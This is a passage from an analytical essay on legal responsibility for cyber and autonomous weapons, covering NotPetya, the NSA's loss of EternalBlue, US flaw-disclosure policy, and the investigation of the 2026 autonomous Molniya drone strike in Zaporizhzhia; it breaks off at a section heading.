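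In other cases, responsibility for mines has depended on what the state knew. After mines damaged two British warships off Albania in 1946, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, that the mines were in its waters and did not warn anyone. Britain did not have to prove that Albania had laid them. The International Law Commission also cites a 1907 treaty under which a neutral country that lays mines off its own coast must notify other countries. It is unclear whether a state that releases a worm has any similar duty to warn.

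### Was NotPetya an indiscriminate attack?

The law of armed conflict bans attacks on civilians and their property. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, which do not distinguish between civilian and military targets. Under Rule 105 of the Tallinn Manual, a cyber weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot direct it at a specific military target or cannot limit its effects as the law requires.

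Schmitt and Biller (2017) applied these rules to NotPetya two weeks after the attack, in *The NotPetya cyber operation as a case study of international law*. CyberScoop's *Tallinn Manual author* reports their conclusion that NotPetya was probably a war crime if several conditions held.

Russia had to be responsible, there had to be an armed conflict, and the victims had to be civilian. NotPetya was not serious enough to start an armed conflict, but Russia was already fighting in Ukraine. Airports and power companies sometimes serve military purposes, but banks, news organisations and civilian hospitals rarely do, and the two lawyers saw no evidence that hitting any of them gave Russia a military advantage.

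The final and most doubtful condition is that NotPetya did enough harm to count as an "attack". Death, injury and physical damage would be enough, but lawyers disagree about a permanent loss of function, and even more about a temporary one. Following the approach of most of the Tallinn experts, CCDCOE's *Scenario 28* treats an operation as an attack if it would make computers stop working and need physical replacement. But a wiped computer often works again after its software is reinstalled. Maersk replaced its computers, but perhaps partly because that was quicker.

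Governments also differ on which cyber operations count as attacks. According to CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, Costa Rica would include even ransomware with temporary and reversible effects, while the Czech Republic looks for effects comparable to those of conventional weapons.

If NotPetya was an attack, the operators' intent affects which ban they violated. They aimed at Ukrainian banks and other civilian organisations, so the damage there would come from a direct attack on civilian property. The damage inside foreign companies' networks is better evidence that the worm was indiscriminate, because the operators could not limit it once it got in. Biller made a similar point when he said of self-copying malware, "You have no control". He slightly overstated it, since NotPetya's operators could at least have chosen whom to send it to.

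Kaminska and colleagues doubt that these rules help much. They say that NotPetya fell below the threshold of a use of force, so the law of armed conflict does not apply. This objection is reasonable for victims in countries at peace with Russia but weaker for victims in Ukraine, where a war was already under way, as they acknowledge.

They also argue that the distinction between an indiscriminate weapon and indiscriminate use of a weapon makes no sense for malware that spreads by itself, because the design determines the use. This is partly right, since Stuxnet's design kept it from damaging other plants wherever it spread. But the harm from NotPetya depended on its use as well as its design. The same code would have done much less harm if the operators had sent it only to a few ministries with no connections abroad.

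For operations outside war, Kaminska and colleagues propose a non-binding norm that states should design their malware not to cause indiscriminate damage. Some governments share this concern. In 2020, Switzerland told a UN working group that states had used cyber tools at random and caused unintended harm. The group could not agree to include the issue in its 2021 final report, so it appeared only in the chair's summary.

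### When a weapon picks the wrong target

Experts have mostly discussed cyber operations and autonomous weapons separately, although many of the same rules apply to both. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, find this separation odd, since Stuxnet was arguably the first highly autonomous weapon.

Suppose an army sends out a drone to find and destroy tanks, and the drone strays into a neutral country and hits a tractor that nobody chose as a target. The US Department of Defense calls this kind of strike an "unintended engagement". Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, considers whether such a strike is a human act, given that the machine selected the target. She concludes that it is the act of the person who used the weapon, and that if a state's armed forces used it, the state is responsible too. Schmitt reaches much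 the same conclusion about autonomous cyber operations, because people program the systems and decide to use them.

Gaeta argues that requiring proof of intent would make it almost impossible to show that a state had broken the laws of war. It would also let a state escape responsibility for more strikes by making its weapons more autonomous. On her view, the neutral country could demand compensation for the tractor without proving what the army intended. It is less clear whether the country could call the strike an armed attack, because the Tallinn majority would look only at the damage, while *Oil Platforms* suggests that the target may matter.

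Convicting an individual is harder because war crimes based on unlawful attacks generally require that the accused meant to cause the harm or knew that it would follow. An officer who could not predict that a drone would mistake a tractor for a tank did not know that the harm would follow. A prosecutor could therefore pursue an officer for intended harm but not for purely accidental harm. The difficult case is an officer who foresaw a risk of harm and accepted it. The outcome might then depend on how likely the officer thought the harm was.

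Prosecuting the programmer is also difficult. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and programmers usually work in peacetime without any particular war in mind. Gaeta notes that another scholar, Marta Bo, disagrees. Bo argues that programmers partly decide how a weapon will comply with the law and could be responsible for a crime they were able to foresee. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. Gaeta suggests that officials who seriously neglected this duty might be personally liable, but she leaves the idea for others to develop.

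A mistaken strike also changes what commanders know. Paul Scharre, whom Gaeta cites, points out that a flaw in one weapon's software is probably present in every identical weapon. The first strike on a tractor might be an accident, but if the army keeps using the same drones near farms without fixing the fault, it has accepted any later strikes on tractors.

The laws of war excuse some honest mistakes, provided they are reasonable. A commander who has good reason to think that a school is a military post does not break the law by attacking it. With an autonomous weapon, the commander may have no belief about the particular target, so the relevant belief is that the weapon can tell tanks from other vehicles well enough in that area. That belief is reasonable if the army tested the weapon around farm machinery, and much less so if it did not. Whether it is reasonable also depends on where the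 weapon is used. William Boothby, another lawyer Gaeta cites, argues that even a weapon that cannot tell civilian from military objects could be lawful if its users keep it to places and times with no civilian objects around.

The Red Cross thinks that the people who plan and carry out attacks must themselves judge, in context, what is a military target and how much civilian harm would be excessive, and that any AI system they use must let them do so. On this view, an army might break the law by using a drone that prevented them from making these judgements, regardless of what it meant the drone to hit. Jensen (2020) disagrees in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, arguing that the law requires a certain analysis but does not require a human to do it, and that machines may one day do it just as well. He also points out that states have never agreed that a person must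 be involved in choosing targets.

### The Geneva decision

At a UN conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years, which may settle some of these questions. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) says the rules could be binding or optional. The Science Diplomat reported that the decision followed 13 years of discussion and the United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement.

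The decision sets a timetable but leaves to further talks what the rules will contain, including how they will treat unintended engagements. In 2019, government experts meeting in Geneva had already listed such engagements among the risks that states should consider when they design, test and deploy these weapons. A rule requiring states to consider that risk might prevent some mistaken strikes, but it would not establish who must pay for the damage from others or whether the victim may respond with force.

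## What responsibility does the maker of a leaked cyber weapon bear?

WannaCry and NotPetya both used EternalBlue, an exploit the NSA had built for its own spying. The NSA therefore originated part of each worm, but others used it in the attacks. Critics say the NSA made both attacks possible, though nobody seriously suggests that it wanted either one.

### How the exploit got out

Three former NSA operators described the tool's history to the *New York Times* in 2019 (reprinted in the NZ Herald). Analysts spent almost a year finding a flaw in Windows and writing code to exploit it. They first called the tool EternalBluescreen because it often crashed the computers it attacked, which could alert the target. It later became reliable, and the NSA used it in many intelligence and counterterrorism operations. Former employees said the agency never seriously considered telling Microsoft about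 the flaw, and kept it secret for more than five years.

Schneier on Security's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* cites a *Washington Post* report on how useful the tool was and how much the NSA worried that others would use it.

The Shadow Brokers, an anonymous group, began publishing stolen NSA tools in August 2016. When the NSA realised that the group had the EternalBlue exploit, it privately warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. The group published EternalBlue on 14 April. WannaCry followed on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June.

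It is not publicly known who took the tools. In 2017 investigators suspected a former insider, according to a CyberScoop report quoted by emptywheel (2017). They were considering suspects other than Harold Martin, a former contractor already charged with taking classified material.

Critics make four separate charges against the NSA, though they often treat them as one failure. They say it kept the flaw secret, failed to guard the tool, warned people too late, and should never have built the tool. Someone could accept one of these charges and reject the rest.

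### Keeping the flaw secret

*The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, is the best-known case against governments keeping software flaws secret. It was published two days after WannaCry appeared. Smith wrote that exploits held by governments had repeatedly leaked and caused widespread damage. Earlier that year, flaws stored by the CIA had appeared on WikiLeaks. He wanted governments to report flaws to software makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them.

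The dates support Smith's argument. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, Microsoft could have fixed it by about 2012. Owners would have had five years to install the patch instead of two months, and many computers in use in 2017 would have come with it. Microsoft was still supporting Windows XP in 2012, so computers running it would have received the patch too.

One defense of keeping the flaw secret is that the intelligence was worth the risk, but outsiders cannot check this because the operations are secret. Another is that a secret flaw does little harm until someone else finds it, which may take years. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* cites a 2017 RAND study of one set of flaws, which generally lasted seven years or more before someone reported them or the software maker unknowingly removed them. That figure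 does not show how often another spy agency had quietly found the same flaw. The second defense also depends on the NSA keeping its own work secure. WannaCry's makers did not have to find the flaw, because someone had stolen the NSA's work and published it.

### Failing to guard the tool

Smith compared the leak to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen", and a former FBI official compared it to leaving a warehouse of automatic weapons unlocked. Matthew Rosenberg, a *New York Times* reporter, said in WJCT's *How U.S. Spies Tried And Failed To Retrieve Stolen Cyberweapons* (2018) that the NSA had lost "pretty much their entire toolkit" over two or three years.

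Admiral Michael Rogers, who ran the NSA at the time of the leak, answered critics in 2019 by asking whether Toyota is responsible if someone welds a bomb to a Toyota pickup truck and drives it into a crowd. "The NSA wrote an exploit that was never designed to do what was done," he said. Tom Burt, a Microsoft vice president, disagreed completely. He said a stolen exploit is "already a bomb" because governments develop exploits as weapons or spying tools.

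Neither comparison fits well. Burt overstates what the NSA lost, because EternalBlue was only a way into a computer and the later attackers supplied the payloads. But Toyota sells trucks to the public for ordinary driving, while EternalBlue was made for breaking into other people's computers. It was more like a key to half the houses in a city, stolen from the locksmith who made it. The burglars are to blame for the burglaries, but the locksmith should have guarded the key better.

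Rogers's underlying point is that the later attackers acted freely. This makes them chiefly responsible, but it doesn't clear the NSA, because the purpose of guarding a dangerous tool is to keep thieves from misusing it. It is harder to say how careless the agency was. Even a well-run agency can lose something to a determined insider, but losing nearly everything suggests weak internal barriers.

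From the NSA's point of view, the damage was probably an accidental effect at first. The agency knew others might get hold of the tool, but there is no public evidence that it thought this likely. Once it learned that the Shadow Brokers had the tool, it could hardly have thought an attack unlikely.

### Warning too late

The date of the NSA's warning is not public. The *New York Times* put it one month before the Shadow Brokers began releasing tools in 2017. A month before the April release would be mid-March, which is too late, because Microsoft issued its patch on 14 March and must have needed time to write and test it. A warning in January or February is more plausible, but still five months or more after the group first appeared. Whether the NSA was slow depends on when it learned that EternalBlue was among the stolen tools.

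The NSA's warning did a lot of good, because without it no Windows user would have had a patch to install. When the exploit came out, Roberts (2017) reported in *Hackers Warn of 'Microsoft Apocalypse' After Latest NSA Leaks* that security researchers were alarmed, then added that Microsoft had announced late that night that it had already patched the flaws. Schneier on Security's *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* credits the warning with preventing "a true disaster".

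A better complaint is that the NSA did not tell the public how serious the flaw was, as Goodin points out in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. Before 14 April the agency had a reason to keep quiet, since an alarm would have drawn attackers to the flaw. That reason no longer applied once the exploit became public on that date, four weeks before WannaCry.

A public alarm would probably have helped only somewhat. WannaCry was itself a very public warning, and two years later hundreds of thousands of computers still lacked the patch. Some owners had good reasons to wait. Axios' *NSA's rogue hacking tool sparks debate* (2019) notes that an untested update can cause chaos on specialised equipment. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA adviser, told a 2019 audience that network administrators have a responsibility to patch, according to CyberScoop. He was right, and Smith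 had said much the same about Microsoft's customers. But as Axios observes, the duty to patch has no bearing on whether the NSA needs more oversight.

### Building it at all

A government that builds a cyber weapon takes on the risk of losing control of it. Secure storage reduces that risk but cannot remove it, because using the weapon can also expose its code to the target.

Rovner (2017), in *Are Cyber Weapons Too Dangerous to Use?*, argues that fears of extensive and lasting collateral damage are exaggerated and need not deter officials. With the computer scientist Tyler Moore, he studied what happened after Stuxnet and after Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of NSA documents. People kept going online in record numbers, companies spent more on defence, and most states kept cooperating with the United States.

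This is weak evidence about EternalBlue. Rovner and Moore measured confidence in the internet, which a shipping company will keep using even after a worm has cost it $300 million. Neither of their two cases destroyed bystanders' data on a large scale. Rovner acknowledges that NotPetya, which appeared two months before his article, lacked Stuxnet's target checks and did real damage to third parties.

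Lin offers a better defence, arguing that people who know how attacks work can test their own systems against them, and that one country's restraint doesn't guarantee anyone else's. This justifies building exploits, but not necessarily keeping one from Microsoft for five years. The charge that the NSA built EternalBlue is therefore the weakest of the four. The strongest case against the NSA combines the first two charges, that it kept a very dangerous flaw open for years and that it failed to protect the tool that exploited it.

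### How much did EternalBlue add?

The NSA's share of the blame for each worm also depends on how much damage the worm would have done without EternalBlue.

Without EternalBlue, the global WannaCry outbreak of May 2017 would almost certainly not have happened. Earlier versions of WannaCry, which the attackers copied by hand, provide an unusually good comparison. They hit at least six organisations, while the version with EternalBlue hit hundreds of thousands of computers. The attackers probably copied part of the exploit from RiskSense's reconstruction, which also depended on the leak.

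Schouwenberg argues in Vice that NotPetya would have done nearly as well without EternalBlue, because it spread mainly by using stolen login credentials. He says professional testers who simulate attacks already preferred that technique. The Maersk infection fits his argument, since the worm had an administrator's password there.

Schouwenberg gives no measurements, though, and the exploit may have mattered more at companies where the first infected computer held no useful password. EternalBlue probably made NotPetya somewhat worse, but it would be wrong to blame the NSA for most of the $10 billion in damage.

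People have also blamed EternalBlue for attacks in which it may have played no part. In May 2019 the *New York Times* reported that it had helped ransomware spread through Baltimore's city government computers. Krebs on Security (2019) then described an analysis that found no trace of EternalBlue in the ransomware, though the attackers could have used it separately. Dave Aitel, a former NSA hacker, said that neither public facts nor his own sources supported the newspaper's account, according to Fortune (2019).

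### Did the NSA break any law?

No treaty requires a state to report software flaws or to keep its hacking tools secure, as Microsoft's campaign for new rules implies. In February 2017, Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* called on governments to adopt international rules protecting civilians from state attacks in peacetime. In May, Smith described the duty to report flaws as a "new requirement".

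States' existing general duties fit leaked cyber weapons poorly. Under the principle of due diligence, a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The International Court of Justice applied this principle to the mines off Albania. The *Tallinn Manual* extends it to cyber operations run from a state's territory or through computers its government controls, but rejects a general duty to prevent operations that nobody has yet planned. Once the exploit was public, WannaCry's makers didn't need American territory or American government computers to use it.

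States also have a duty to prevent serious cross-border harm from hazardous activities, such as running a chemical plant near a frontier. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on the subject cover only harm through physical consequences. A stockpile of exploits is arguably hazardous in the same way, but EternalBlue mostly harmed data, and only after other people had chosen to use it. The NSA's loss of the tool also did not make the United States an accomplice, since a state is responsible for assisting another's unlawful act only if it does so knowingly.

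A group of UN experts, including Americans, agreed in 2015 that states should encourage the reporting of software flaws and try to prevent malicious tools from spreading. The NSA's conduct is hard to reconcile with these norms, but they are voluntary. Britain would probably have had no legal claim against the United States for the damage to its hospitals.

### The American disclosure process

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a flaw. According to Zero Day, an agency that finds an unknown flaw tells a central office and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies have five days to say how either choice would affect their work, and if they disagree, a board votes. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to act. Otherwise, the board reconsiders every year, or sooner if it learns that criminals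 or foreign states are exploiting the flaw.

The government created the process in 2010, but Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that for the first few years the NSA mostly reviewed its own discoveries internally. The agency must have found the EternalBlue flaw by about 2012, so other agencies may have had no say in the original decision. It is not publicly known whether the board later reviewed the flaw.

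Five months after NotPetya, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) made disclosing a software flaw the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. But the rules exempt flaws that an agency buys under a confidentiality agreement or gets from a foreign government on similar terms. Except for a duty to report to Congress, the process is policy rather than law, so a president can change it.

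Rogers said the government disclosed 91 percent of the flaws it found. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a one-page document from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, reports 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023, including 10 flaws that the board had reconsidered from earlier years. If the 91 percent rate still applied to the other 29, the board would have kept only about three new flaws that year. The office has not published the number kept, and a count is a poor measure of risk because one flaw like the one EternalBlue exploited can matter more than dozens of minor ones.

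In April 2026 alone, Anthropic's AI model Mythos found 90 critical flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, according to a ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt. A manager said it was finding them faster than Microsoft could patch them. If AI finds flaws this quickly, fewer will probably stay secret for governments to use (Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*). This weakens the old argument that nobody else is likely to find a flaw the NSA keeps. A yearly review also looks slow compared with the deadlines set by Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws. The team will shorten its disclosure window to 60 days in 2027 and 30 days in 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). But reporting a flaw protects people less if the software's maker already has a long queue of others to fix.

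*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the process has to change because of this flood of flaws. The White House has instead added a separate body. According to the law firm Steptoe, an executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing flaws, and its members include the NSA's director. It started work in July under the name Gold Eagle. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much but that the clearinghouse might help organisations decide what to patch first.

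Cyber weapons may also become harder to guard, because more organisations may soon hold them. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum in August 2026 letting vetted private companies conduct offensive cyber operations.

### Stolen models, captured drones, exports and chips

The maker of an autonomous weapon, or of a part for one, can also lose control of what it made.

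| | Made for attacks? | How someone else gets it | What the maker can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | Yes, to break into computers | Theft and publication | Tell Microsoft, which can fix the flaw |
| Targeting model | Yes | Theft or copying | Very little |
| Captured drone | Yes | Loss in battle | Change the drones it builds next |
| Exported weapon | Yes | Sale | Withhold updates, spare parts and further sales |
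| Civilian chip | No | Ordinary sale, often through resellers | Stop supplying a reseller |

A targeting model is software that recognises targets, such as tanks in a camera image. It most resembles EternalBlue because a thief can copy it perfectly and the maker can't get it back. The criticism that the maker failed to guard it therefore applies almost unchanged. But the maker can't be faulted in the same way for secrecy, because EternalBlue depended on a flaw that Microsoft could repair, while a tank-recognition model depends on the appearance of tanks.

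The maker of a stolen autonomous weapon might have to reveal the weapon's known flaws. Suppose its engineers know that the model sometimes mistakes tractors for tanks, and an enemy steals it. A warning might save farmers, but it would also help the enemy build a better weapon. The NSA did not face this dilemma with EternalBlue, because Microsoft's patch protected computers without improving anyone's exploit.

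Rogers's defence would also be weaker for a stolen targeting model, because the model selects what to attack, whereas EternalBlue did not select whose files to destroy. If the thief uses the model unchanged and it attacks a tractor by mistake, the error comes from the maker's work. If the thief retrains it to recognise ambulances, Rogers's defence holds, because the maker never designed it to do that. The theft also contributes less to the harm if the thief could have got an equally good model from public software, much as NotPetya's operators may have gained little from EternalBlue.

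Armies expect to lose drones in battle, so a captured drone is not in itself evidence of carelessness. Building and using the weapon at all is a more fitting charge, since fielding it exposes it to copying. The army can still be at fault if it left the targeting software unencrypted, because an enemy that extracts the software from one drone can install it in thousands.

An exported weapon is the least like EternalBlue, because its maker, whether a government or a company, chose to hand it over and cannot blame a thief for what the customer does with it. A maker that sold the weapon knowing that the customer had been firing on towns would have accepted civilian deaths as an effect of the sale. The law is also clearer about exports. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires its members to assess, before they export the main types of conventional weapon, whether the buyer might use them for serious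 violations of the laws of war. It has no equivalent requirement for governments that lose an exploit.

Rogers's truck comparison works best for civilian chips. Investigators have found an Nvidia computing module in a drone, but such parts also run factory robots and cameras, and a manufacturer that sells them openly can rarely know where each one ends up. The comparison works less well if the manufacturer learns that a reseller is supplying a weapons factory and keeps filling the orders.

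## What can investigators learn when an autonomous weapon picks the target?

On 6 July 2026, Russian forces sent about six small Molniya drones to Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. According to Ukrainian investigators, operators directed one towards a gas station and let its software choose what to hit there. The drone failed to get round a nearby apartment building, crashed into a wall and exploded close to people who were sheltering. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

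People had chosen the gas station as the target, and the drone missed and struck nearby. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop", but the phrase applies only to the last step of the attack.

### The wreckage

The *New York Times* published the investigators' findings on 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that article, says the drones had cameras but no antennas to link them to an operator, and that none of the group was transmitting. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The data were not encrypted, so experts could open stored images of the terrain, which the drones could use to stay on course, and read code listing the kinds of object the makers had trained them to attack, reportedly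 including propane tanks.

The list of target types is the most informative of these finds because it is much harder to explain than the others unless the software was choosing targets. A drone without an antenna may simply be flying to preset coordinates, as DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out. A Molniya might also carry a Jetson only for navigation. DroneXL's own account of an earlier Russian drone, the V2U, describes a Jetson comparing camera pictures with stored terrain to navigate when satellite signals are jammed, so DroneXL goes a little too far in saying that a drone flying to preset coordinates would have no use for the module.

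Outsiders cannot verify the list. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, but neither step verified the contents of the code. The newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Meduza reports that the unencrypted module came from the drone that struck the city, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) mentions modules in the wreckage of other drones. If the list came from another drone, investigators are assuming that both ran the same software. That assumption is plausible for a mass-produced model but less reliable during a series of tests.

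Investigators were also lucky to get any data. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that an autonomous Molniya which Ukrainian crews brought down that month had a second detonation circuit, set to destroy the drone if anyone opened its cover (Euromaidan Press, *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected*, 2026). Its makers evidently wanted to keep the contents from Ukraine, though they had not encrypted them. Drones that work properly destroy most of the evidence, so investigators learn mainly from those that malfunction or that defenders bring down.

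### Who sent the drone, and what was it looking for?

Russian forces almost certainly launched the drone. The Molniya is a Russian design with a declared range of up to 40 kilometres, and Beskrestnov had warned on 3 July that Russian forces were using the autonomous version in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). The Nvidia module does not help identify the attacker, because resellers supply it widely and Ukraine is testing target-selecting drones of its own. It is less certain which unit launched the drone. Euromaidan Press cites preliminary Ukrainian assessments that point to the 50th Varyag brigade, working alongside an elite drone unit called Rubicon.

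Evidence from outside the drone supports the list of targets. *Russia's new target* (Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports a Ukrainian count of more than 200 gas stations hit in June and July. Rubicon posted a video of nine such strikes. Beskrestnov said in an interview that Russian troops had used V2U drones against gas stations in Kharkiv in May, according to Gwara Media's summary, *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). Even without trusting the code, there is good reason to think that Russian units meant to hit gas stations.

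Investigators can still learn less from the list than from Stuxnet's target checks, which programmers had written as exact conditions. The software in a drone like this typically learns from example pictures. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that even the people running such a system do not fully understand what it has learned. The words "propane tank" in the code show what the makers wanted the drone to find, but not everything it might mistake for one. To find those mistakes, investigators would have to run the recovered software on pictures of other objects, such as water tanks and lorries.

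Nobody seems to know which object this drone had selected. DroneXL says it was most likely the propane tanks, but the published summaries don't mention a recording of the final seconds. The drone may have recognised a propane tank, picked something else or still been searching when it hit the wall.

That gap would matter more if the software had been allowed to search a larger area. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has already picked out. The Harpy drone can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Investigators who know where a crew fired a HARM can make a good guess at the intended radar, but with a Harpy they can work out only the general area. The Zaporizhzhia drone was more like the HARM, because the drone's operators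 had chosen the site.

The deaths need a separate judgement. The operators presumably did not want their drone to hit a wall, but they did want an explosion at a gas station in a city. The city's acting mayor counted 54 strikes on gas stations in the 24 days to 27 July, which killed four people and injured 29, or more than one casualty for every two strikes. This drone probably killed three of the four, since the period includes 6 July. Anyone planning such strikes could foresee that they would hurt people, so the deaths were at least an accepted effect.

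The acting mayor called the campaign "deliberate terrorism", and if she is right, harming civilians was one of its aims. Investigators cannot determine this from the code, because a drone that looks for propane tanks will endanger the people beside them whatever its operators want. Local air defence officials told the *New York Times* that they do not know why Russia chose gas stations and military recruitment offices for its tests.

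Russia also appears to have accepted the risk of a miss. Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, thinks the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so they can fix them. Anyone testing an unfinished weapon over an inhabited city must expect it to hit some homes by mistake.

UNIDIR defines an accident with an autonomous weapon as harm to people its users did not mean to harm, or harm at an unintended time or place. The strike fits the second part because the drone exploded in the wrong place. But if the drone had hit the propane tanks, it might have killed just as many people, and nobody would have called it an accident.

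### Five ways to hit something the operators did not choose

In other cases, an autonomous weapon might attack something its operators never had in mind. Scharre and UNIDIR list many possible causes, including coding errors, poor training and enemy deception. The table groups the main causes by the traces they would leave. The last column gives only a first guess about intent.

| What goes wrong | Trace | Grade of intent it suggests |
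|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | A log or video in which the software's label does not match the object | Accidental, unless the army knew of the fault |
| Right class, wrong object | Nothing unusual in the software; the attack conflicts with the orders | Often accepted |
| Drift through jamming | A lost or distorted signal, then a departure from the planned route | Accidental at first, accepted if it keeps happening |
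| Enemy interference | False signals, altered code or a decoy | Accidental for the operators, aimed at for the enemy |
| Unexpected interaction | Logs that look normal separately and make sense only together | Accidental |

### Mistaken identity

On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The Patriot's software had mistaken the aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars, and a separate system for recognising friendly aircraft also failed. The operator trusted the software's identification and approved the shot. Because the operator approved it, the Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon.

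The United States did not want to kill British airmen, but a Pentagon advisory panel later wrote that the recognition system had performed poorly in many training exercises. The panel also noted that 60 Patriot batteries were deployed while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, which gave the batteries millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. A disaster was very unlikely in any one encounter but much more likely over the whole campaign. Whether the deaths count as an accepted effect depends on whether anyone in charge had considered the risk over the whole campaign. Scharre reports nothing to suggest that anyone had, so "accidental but careless" seems the fairer description.

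Modern image recognition makes this kind of error harder to interpret. In a study that Scharre cites, networks were more than 99.6 percent confident that patterns resembling static were animals or familiar objects. If a drone's log recorded near-certainty that a tractor was a tank, that would be good evidence that the software made a mistake, but no evidence that anybody had taught it to attack tractors. Investigators with a working copy of the software could show it similar pictures to see whether it repeated the error.

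### The right kind of object in the wrong place

A drone sent to destroy fuel tanks at a military depot might instead attack a fuel tank behind a school. Its log would show a correct identification and a successful attack. Investigators would have to compare the attack with the orders to tell that something had gone wrong, and the attacking army would probably keep those orders secret.

Investigators can still learn from what the army told the weapon to look for and how large an area it told it to search. Someone who lets a drone search a whole town for vehicles has accepted that it will find vehicles nobody picked out. If the weapon was told to look for a rare military object in a small area, a strike on something else is more likely to be an accident.

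In a possible example from May 2025, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together (Bondar, 2026, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*). If the drones did this by themselves, they had probably recognised the kinds of object their makers wanted them to, and the decision to let them leave the route would be the evidence of acceptance.

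But an operator may have redirected the May drones, which may have had modems for the mobile phone network. Bondar also writes that V2Us intercepted by Ukraine in June and July 2025 still contained such modems, and that only those from October and November had no means of communication. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* cautions that other sources had not confirmed Ukraine's classification of the V2U as an AI weapon. Even if the V2U can select targets, it may not have selected this one.

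(Bondar herself later called the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians, which suggests that she did not regard the May attack as an established earlier case.)

A weapon can also find the right object and then lose it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks onto an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The recorded lock is unusually good evidence of intent because it shows the intended target just before the error. If the drone had swerved into a crowd, the same footage would have helped its operators argue that they had not aimed at the crowd. Earlier Molniya drones had a comparable system. After an operator selected a moving object that stood out from its background, the system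 followed it, but it could not distinguish a tank from a tractor.

### Drones that stray

Russian drones have repeatedly entered Romania, a NATO member that borders Ukraine. In July, OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute, reported that Romania's defence ministry had counted 33 airspace violations since the full-scale invasion began, and 18 incursions in 2026 alone. People had found drones or fragments at about 50 places. Investigators identified one drone shot down on 24 July as a Russian Shahed and were still examining two other aircraft.

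These cases probably did not involve software choosing the wrong target. Beskrestnov said in September that it was only a matter of time before Shaheds used AI to identify targets, which implies most did not yet do so. But autonomous weapons also have to navigate, and one that drifts over a border may find a target that matches its criteria in the wrong country.

If a wrecked drone's memory survived, it could help investigators tell drift from a deliberate incursion. A stored destination in Ukraine and a record of lost satellite signals would point to jamming, while a destination in Romania would suggest that someone had sent the drone there. For the aircraft of 24 July, investigators established only the type of drone, which shows who made it but not why it crossed the border.

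Russia had carried out more than 100 attacks near the Romanian border during the war. Even if jamming caused every incursion, Russia had accepted the later ones by continuing to attack so close to the border. Investigators cannot tell from the number of incursions whether Russia also wanted some of them, perhaps to test Romania's defences.

Jamming is a less convincing excuse for the autonomous Molniya, which has no control link for an enemy to cut and can navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. If such a drone strayed, investigators would want to know whether the landscape had changed since the images were taken. An army that loaded old images of a heavily bombed city could probably have foreseen the problem.

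### Interference by an enemy

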